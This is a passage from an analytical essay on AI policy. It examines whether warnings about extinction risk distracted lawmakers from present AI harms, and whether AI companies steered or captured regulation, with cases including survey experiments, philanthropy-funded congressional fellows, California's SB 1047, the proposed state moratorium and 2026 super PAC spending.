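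Those who think it did argue that legislatures have little time and that the end of humanity makes a more gripping story than biased hiring software, police cameras or the monitoring of warehouse workers, so hearings, grants and expert staff go to catastrophic risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a shift can reinforce itself. In this view, companies benefit because a rule about some future system barely affects them today, while a rule on bias or surveillance affects products they already sell. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies use talk of extinction to look careful, which reduces the pressure on them to fix the harms they cause now.

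Company interests didn't all favor one position, though. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who runs the model developer Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. Both companies were building large language models, so an executive could see a commercial advantage in either position.

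The converse claim is that concern with present harms delayed policy work on frontier models. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a short online post, lists one version of this claim, which is that laws already cover the harms of today's systems but hardly any cover extinction-level threats. The record before 2023 gives the converse claim some support, since the National Science and Technology Council in 2016 and Representative Barbara Comstock in 2018 both put general AI behind more immediate problems. But both also thought general AI was decades away, which would have been reason enough to put it off even without more urgent problems.

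In September 2026 a bipartisan group of House members also complained about delay, urging their leaders to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). President Trump had largely dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering, Hallas (2026) reported that month in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*. That was a bigger obstacle for the group than any competing concern about bias.

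"Distraction" could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that legislators spend less time on them, or that money and skilled staff move to other work. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a foundation can move its grants without voters noticing, and a committee chair can ignore a subject that worries most of the country. Researchers have tested the effect on the public far more carefully than the effect on legislators.

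### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

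Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: capability (how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem, or to be able to cause it), likelihood (the chance of it happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Hoes and Gilardi added likelihood and impact for the second experiment because they realised that the capability question mixed the two.

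As Hoes and Gilardi intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Under the distraction hypothesis, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted *p*-values correct for this.

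| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

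Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is reliably so. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the impact rating, which narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment. It did not recur in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. The results are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, but the article's title is firmer than the mixed findings on impact justify. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

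Participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Similarly, when Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, concern rose more when a message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If so, those campaigns drew little public attention away from present harms.

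None of this evidence measures how committees spend their time. Someone answering a survey can give every risk a higher score, but a committee with limited time has to choose among them. The first two experiments included a ranking of outcomes, which comes closer to such a choice, but the article's test of the distraction hypothesis uses only the ratings. The design also leaves out competition for space in the news. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about police cameras, and readers would then miss a story that might have worried them. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing would not detect that effect.

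The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction risk doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open whether it affects funding and regulatory attention. Public opinion may have little influence on Congress anyway, since Schiff's Twitter data did not show the public reliably leading Congress on ethics.

### Searches, followers and grants

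Grunewald's analysis, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023, covers some of what the experiments leave out. He concluded that attention to extinction risk had probably not reduced attention to current harms so far, though he called each piece of evidence weak on its own. He and his readers both had reason to welcome that conclusion. He disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the people concerned about extinction than to those concerned about current harms. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems.

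Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had introduced bipartisan bills since June on subjects including workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to extinction, and the organisers had said that existing national and international processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. Grunewald did not compare the number of bills in Congress with an earlier period, so the bills show that work on present harms continued but not whether it slowed.

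His search data are more systematic. He took Google searches from January 2022 onwards for 14 topics, among them algorithmic bias, five well-known critics of the industry and five organisations. In simplified form, his model was:

interest in a topic = *a* + *b* × interest in extinction risk + *c* × interest in AI generally + error

A negative *b* would suggest distraction. The 95 percent confidence interval included zero for ten of the 14 topics. For each standard deviation increase in interest in extinction risk, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Grunewald called copyright the one possible exception, but added that most people who search for it are not thinking about AI. In his table, "AI ethics" is another possible exception, with an estimate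 of −0.1 and an interval from −0.24 to −0.02. The estimate is small, and searches for AI ethics still rose by a full standard deviation after the spring of 2023, but this topic is the closest to what the critics were worried about.

The model assumes that nothing else drives interest in both extinction risk and the other topic, which Grunewald admitted was untrue. It also implies that interest in extinction risk slightly reduces searches for Paul Christiano, who is known for working on that risk. An effect of 0.1 in either direction therefore means little. Critics' Twitter follower counts, a simpler indicator, grew at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction stories as before it, and those of Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan all jumped suddenly.

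On money, Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of work on present harms. Dividing each grant by its length gives a rough yearly figure:

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

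Ten American philanthropies also announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to such work, with no stated timeline. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they can't show whether the grants would have grown faster without the extinction warnings. Foundations also take months to decide, so any change of priorities in mid-2023 might not have shown up by December. Grunewald's fifth strand, a comparison with environmentalism, was inconclusive because he found it hard to say whether climate change had distracted rich countries from air pollution.

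Narayanan, who had spoken at one of Schumer's forums, later gave up the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the argument had proved true of policy either, because safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order.

### Philanthropy-funded fellows in Congress and the agencies

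In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who were running the AI forums with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Politico described a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks", and critics feared this focus would divert Congress from rules that would bind companies sooner.

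Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy's website lists the 2022 fellows, their hosts and the programme's cost, $2,869,940. The funder was also open about its aims, saying in its call for applications that the programme was for people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. That phrase covers more than extinction, but it shows that the funder preferred some concerns to others when it chose the first fellows.

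The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, grew out of the programme and took it over. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that the fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. One fellow had audited AI tools for equity, which is work on present harms, and another had helped run the government's programme of free home COVID tests. Zwetsloot also said that people who have worked for AI companies are sometimes among the companies' sharper critics.

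Fellows have been less prominent in the public argument. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) reports that some have published essays against apocalyptic predictions and heavy regulation. By its count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the watchdog POGO told the newspaper that fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies in which their funder had a stake. His objection holds whatever the fellows believe, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

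All of this shows where fellows were placed, but there is much less evidence of what resulted. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to write it. Even if the fellow had helped, that would be little evidence of distraction, since the bill concerned exports and could have drawn attention from bias or surveillance only by taking up the senator's time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a supporter's evaluation, reports that every fellow who finished had stayed in policy or public service, which is also evidence of placement rather than results.

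The best evidence of an effect on policy comes from Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND and a former member of Horizon's advisory board. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. If Matheny was right, people close to this network helped to put frontier models into Biden's order. But nobody has produced a draft of the order showing that its drafters cut a provision on present harms on the network's advice.

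In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz opened an inquiry into agencies' use of staff paid by outside organisations (Axios' *Scoop* (2024)). The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this. Cruz wrote to four agencies to ask whether they had used such staff to carry out Biden's order (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). His complaint was nearly the reverse of Politico's, because he feared that the fellows would produce too much regulation and write it to suit large AI companies.

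Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser, came to government under the same law from a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). The article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Likewise, the senators may have wanted an AI fellow because they already cared about the subject.

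These offices had few other sources of help. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment so that members need not depend on the industry. Zwetsloot agrees that the government needs permanent in-house expertise of this kind. Groups outside government have also been accused of hidden sponsorship. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported in September that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI.

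### What hearings and bills would have to show

The record gives only weak support to the claim that talk of extinction risk drew lawmakers' attention from present harms. The extinction statement cannot have ended the House Oversight Committee's run of hearings on face recognition, which stopped in January 2020, more than three years before the statement. Only one of Schumer's nine forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios". His group's roadmap left out face recognition, as the critics would have predicted, but it also asked for little on frontier models. In Europe, companies' complaints about cost did far more than fear of extinction to delay the rules for high-risk systems.

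A proper test would begin with the transcripts of all AI-related hearings from about 2019 to 2026, found with equally thorough search terms for each subject. Researchers would sort the sentences into four categories: present harms; catastrophe; economic growth and competition with China; and everything else. Growth and competition need their own category because they may have crowded out both present harms and catastrophe, particularly after Republicans took the Senate in 2025. Without it, a researcher might blame extinction warnings for displacing hearings on present harms when the focus on an "AI race" displaced them.

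Attention share alone would mislead here, since the share for bias falls whenever Congress adds hearings on catastrophe. A rising count of hearings on bias would not clear the warnings either, since it might have risen faster without them. The test needs a comparison between committees that took up extinction risk after May 2023 and similar committees that did not:

displacement = (growth in present-harm hearings where the committee did not take up extinction risk) − (growth where it did)

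Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group of committees held 10 hearings on present harms in the two years before the statement. In the next two years, the committees that took up extinction risk held 12 and the others held 18. Hearings rose by 2 in the first group and 8 in the second, so displacement would be 6 hearings, even though both groups had become more active. If the first group had held 18 or more, the claim of displacement would fail. The calculation assumes that hearings would otherwise have increased by the same number in both groups, which a researcher could check against the years before 2023.

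The same comparison is needed for bills, with more weight on committee votes than on introductions. It would also be useful to compare offices that took a fellow with offices that asked for one and found no match, since both groups wanted help with AI. That would require Horizon to release its list of unsuccessful requests.

Conversely, if talk of present harms drew attention from extinction risk, the committees that spent the most time on bias and surveillance before 2023 should have been slower than others to examine language models. In one case that suggests otherwise, the House Oversight Committee had held four hearings on face recognition and was still among the first to hold one prompted by ChatGPT.

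## Did companies steer attention away from rules on their own models?

Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, two weeks after asking the Senate to license the most capable AI models. By 2025 he was rejecting most of the specific rules that senators put to him. Critics see this change as part of a wider effort by AI companies to protect themselves, but they often conflate two accusations. One is that companies diverted officials' attention from frontier models, and the other is that companies captured the policy officials made on those models.

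### What would count as capture

In ProMarket, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes regulatory capture as regulation that consistently moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it covers. Capture can range from officials leaning slightly too far towards companies to the industry in effect writing the policy. Because the public interest is hard to define, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the laws passed by an elected legislature. An agency is captured to the extent that it departs from those laws under industry pressure.

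That yardstick is of little use for frontier models because Congress had passed no general law on them by the end of 2024, so federal officials had no statute to depart from. A claim that companies captured American AI policy therefore depends on a view of what policy the public interest required, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to company money.

A policy that an industry likes is not by itself proof of capture. Researchers have long found that regulation often matches what the regulated industry wanted, but few have ruled out other explanations, as Carpenter and Moss (2013) point out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. Officials may be representing constituents who work in the industry, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Bad policy is not proof either, because laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce rules that favour some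 groups over others, as The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes.

The people making the accusation have interests of their own. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that those who had lost a policy fight were more likely to call the process captured.

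People use the word "capture" for opposite complaints about AI companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep out new competitors. Altman's call for licensing in 2023 was an attempt at capture on this theory, and his opposition to regulation in 2025 was also one on a broader definition that includes lobbying for weak rules. If the accusation fits both positions, a company's position can't show whether the accusation is true.

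### What experts and reporters describe

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how companies influence American AI policy. It draws on 17 anonymous interviews from January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

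Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees said that companies warn that regulation could mean losing a race with China, and hold workshops for policymakers on which harms matter most. They also publish voluntary safety policies that officials may then treat as the starting point for a law. One researcher complained that companies keep attention on generated text and images, while police and military uses go unexamined. Other interviewees said that companies want rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the models, which would put most of the duties on their customers.

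Interviewees mentioned advocacy, meaning direct contact with officials through private meetings, dinners and panels, in thirteen interviews. One interviewee said elected officials feel they cannot refuse to see lobbyists. Trade associations add to the pressure by making one position look like a whole industry's consensus. Larger companies may have more say in that position.

Academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers whom policymakers consult, came up in ten interviews. University laboratories can't afford the computing power to study the largest models, so they depend on companies for it and may choose projects that suit those companies. A company can also fund academics who already agree with it, so that their views reach more people without the company having to change anyone's mind.

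These counts are less striking than they look, partly because the interviewer showed people a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most, so nobody had to think of agenda-setting unprompted. The definition of agenda-setting is also broad enough to include telling officials that one policy goal matters more than another, which every campaign group does. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried that it could happen, and mostly that it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

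*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports instead. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles with one another in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

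The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, their choices had no mechanisms in common. They settled the differences by discussion.

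An "instance" in this study is a reported tactic, whether or not it worked. One mechanism, "government adopting industry framing", would include an official who reached the same view independently. Many other instances concern alleged breaches of copyright, privacy or competition law, which may be serious but don't show that anyone changed what a legislature was examining. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not address causal effects on regulation, although they also call capture an emergency.

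Interviews show what well-placed people believe, and news reports show the attempts that journalists found and thought worth covering. Neither method compares what officials did with what they would have done if the companies had stayed silent. Researchers have made such comparisons for agency dockets, with mixed results.

### Safety research as an argument against rules

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine a subtler form of influence: companies using their own safety work to argue against binding rules. They compare this to backburning, where firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel. A company that already has a safety policy can argue that a law is unnecessary, or that it should copy the company's policy.

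Yew and Judge's main example is testing. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic promise to add safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a set level of danger, and they describe these tests as rigorous enough to rely on. But when governments propose rules, the same companies call the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI did so in 2023 when it asked the US government to help develop better tests. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that the two claims support each other, because calling the tests immature justifies more research, which makes the tests look more scientific and voluntary promises based on them seem sufficient.

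The two claims are compatible, though. A test can be good enough to prompt a company to take precautions but too unreliable for a court to base a fine on. The science really is immature, since METR has trouble writing tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Yew and Judge accept that safety techniques may work as advertised, and their argument is about how companies use them politically.

Their evidence for that use is mostly company statements, which show that companies tried, but it includes one case with a result. Google told the EU in 2021 that open-source software should be outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. But volunteers and universities also release open-source models, so the exemption benefited them too.

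Voluntary policies have not always prevented regulation, either. The EU's code of practice and a 2025 California law both require or expect large developers to write safety frameworks like those that companies had first adopted voluntarily. The companies' policies gave legislators something to copy, which made it easier to pass a law, though perhaps a milder one than legislators would have written from scratch.

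### What Altman told the Senate in 2023 and 2025

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman said he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away. He also suggested safety standards and independent audits. That June, OpenAI told the Commerce Department in writing that it supported licensing for very capable future models, so licensing was company policy for a time rather than an improvised answer.

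Hendrix's news site, Tech Policy Press, published a transcript and summary of the May 2025 Commerce Committee hearing. According to the summary, Altman said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". When senators asked about the milder idea of having NIST set standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it", though he added that it could be helpful. Later he said he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A licence is a form of approval before release, so he had changed his position.

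Altman could have changed his mind even without a financial interest in doing so. In the two years between the hearings, ChatGPT grew to more than 500 million weekly users without causing the kind of disaster that licensing was meant to prevent. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model suggested that Chinese developers were close behind, which made delay look riskier. Altman had also seen the EU turn a general wish for regulation into a long, detailed law.

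But Altman had proposed licensing mainly for models more powerful than those of 2023, and two safe years with weaker models are little evidence that more powerful ones would be safe. In his opening statement in 2025, he recalled his earlier appearance and how new ChatGPT had been, but did not mention his licensing proposal or explain why he no longer supported it. OpenAI was then building a very large data centre in Texas and wanted the government's help with energy and infrastructure. His change of position could reflect a sincere change of mind, a commercial calculation or both.

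Altman's 2025 testimony came too late to have steered attention away from rules on companies' own models. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI in January, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, was already attacking European-style rules before Altman spoke. Altman was agreeing with people who had power over his company. His 2023 testimony, if it moved attention at all, moved it towards frontier models.

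Companies are also accused of supporting regulation in public and opposing it in private. Wei and colleagues write that this is common, but they cite only two press articles as evidence, one of them apparently Perrigo's report on OpenAI's submission to the EU. That submission opposed one broad legal category and did not reject all rules. The best test is to compare a company's public statements with its requests on a single bill, and a California bill makes this possible.

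### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the summer it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and guard against "critical harms" such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

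OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill. OpenAI told Wiener that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. In July Anthropic offered its support if Wiener made certain changes. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported the bill in late August. The nonprofit groups sponsoring it included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies asked the governor to sign the bill.

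AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes large parts of the industry fighting even this narrow bill "with all their might". That is a fair description of the companies that opposed it. OpenAI's opposition contrasts most clearly with Altman's testimony, because the bill required less than the licensing he had proposed 15 months earlier. OpenAI said Congress should act instead, and Altman had proposed a federal agency, but Congress was not close to creating one.

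Wiener amended the bill in August and named Anthropic when he announced the changes, although he had not accepted everything it wanted.

| Subject | Before August 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| New state agency | A Frontier Model Division would oversee developers | Dropped |
| Penalties before any harm | The attorney general could seek them for unsafe practices | Only if there was an imminent threat to public safety |
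| False statements to the state | Could count as perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Duty of developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | "Reasonable care" |

This sequence is good evidence of influence. A company published its requests, and a few weeks later the sponsor changed the bill and gave the company some of the credit. It was capture if the public would have been better off with the earlier version. Anthropic thought that detailed rules written before anyone knew the best precautions would lead developers to take the wrong ones. Supporters of the stronger version could reply that a penalty after mass deaths comes too late. After the amendments, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. His remark about not legislating too early therefore came from someone whose company ended up leaning towards the bill.

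Some politicians opposed the bill with arguments of their own. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a letter that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored demonstrated harms such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes. Her district includes part of Silicon Valley, and she may have been representing her constituents, repeating an industry argument or saying what she thought. Her letter is one of the few clear cases of a politician using present harms as a reason to reject rules on frontier models. Critics of extinction warnings had feared the reverse, that talk of future catastrophes would distract from present harms.

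Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That argument would lead to a law covering more developers, which the companies had not asked for. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether anyone was using a system in a risky setting, an objection that resembles the companies' preference for regulating uses. In the month before the veto, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes.

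The companies had a motive to defeat SB 1047, and they lobbied against it before Newsom's veto. Nobody can show that he would have signed it without their lobbying, since prominent Democrats and academics also pressed him to refuse. California then spent a second legislative session on frontier models. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

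### Taking the subject away from the states

Preemption comes closer to diversion than anything in the fight over SB 1047, because it would stop state legislatures from acting on a subject they had already taken up. Companies reasonably argue that, without preemption, a model sold nationwide might have to meet fifty different sets of rules, which would be harder for a small developer than for Google. This argument is stronger when Congress offers a national rule to replace the state laws than when it only blocks them.

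In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. Two months later the House passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no national safety rules to replace state ones. Lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies supported the moratorium, but Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt and proposing a federal transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

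Tech Policy Press's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warned that a weak federal law could be as harmful as no law. It called instead for testing before and after release, limits on data collection and stronger antitrust enforcement. By then opponents expected the companies to return with another proposal.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Birhane and colleagues say the order banned state regulation, which overstates its effect, since a president can't repeal a state law. Members of Congress were still arguing about preempting state AI laws in August 2026.

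The moratorium passes the first two tests for diversion, because companies had a motive and OpenAI made its request before the House voted. It is less clear that it passes the third, because Republicans who favoured light regulation already had a precedent and did not need a company to suggest one. At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz cited the light regulation of the early internet as a model, including Congress's 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. The AI moratorium also failed to divert attention from state AI laws, because its supporters made them a national issue by trying to block them for ten years.

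### Election money in 2026

In August 2025, about eight weeks after the Senate vote, people from the industry announced Leading the Future, a new network for influencing legislators. It is built around a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The network's founding donors included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who had urged Congress in 2016 to monitor AI closely. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 had predicted that donations would become important. Andreessen Horowitz had already said that it would oppose candidates it considered hostile to technology.

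*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs' aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them, and calls the PACs "backed by OpenAI". The Intercept's reporting is more precise and attributes much of Leading the Future's money to an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. Brockman's donations were not OpenAI's, although voters and legislators may not have seen much difference.

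By February 2026, the main developers were financing opposing campaigns. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to the parent organisation of Public First, a rival network that supported candidates who favoured AI regulation. Meta set up its own super PACs.

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, had written a bill regulating frontier models as a member of the New York State Assembly. He lost the Democratic primary in June. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

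Bores had strong opponents, and Public First's side spent heavily too, so his defeat doesn't show that the spending against him worked. His remark about attention is more relevant here, though he had an interest in making it. A super PAC that spends millions against the author of an AI bill gives reporters a reason to write about the bill.

Leading the Future was more cautious afterwards. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If so, the public record of this spending has some of the same gaps as lobbying reports.

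White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and found that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result in November. The two industries had spent $74.7 million in the races they lost and $28.3 million in those they won. Much of this was probably crypto money, because the AI groups had put little into contested races by late October. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, adds that the groups' many victories came in races they were always going to win. Claims of a high success rate are therefore weak evidence of their influence.

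*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Public First, itself a participant, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". A simpler explanation is that Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans in close races would often have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

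The spending could still have worked as a threat. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to introduce an AI bill, and nobody would record the decision. Bachrach and Baratz's account of nondecisions describes this kind of power. Members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill on frontier models and called for guardrails that same year, so any such threat was not enough to silence Congress. For the states, a researcher could compare how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after the Bores race, separating those who planned to run for Congress from those who did not. Those who planned to run had more to fear from a super PAC.

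Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that voters' opposition to data centres helped to decide important races. Data centres raise questions about electricity, water and land, and a legislature can spend months on those without discussing what a frontier model can do. If the new Congress spends its AI hearings on electricity prices, attention will have moved away from the models themselves. But AI companies had strong reason to avoid that argument, because they need the data centres.
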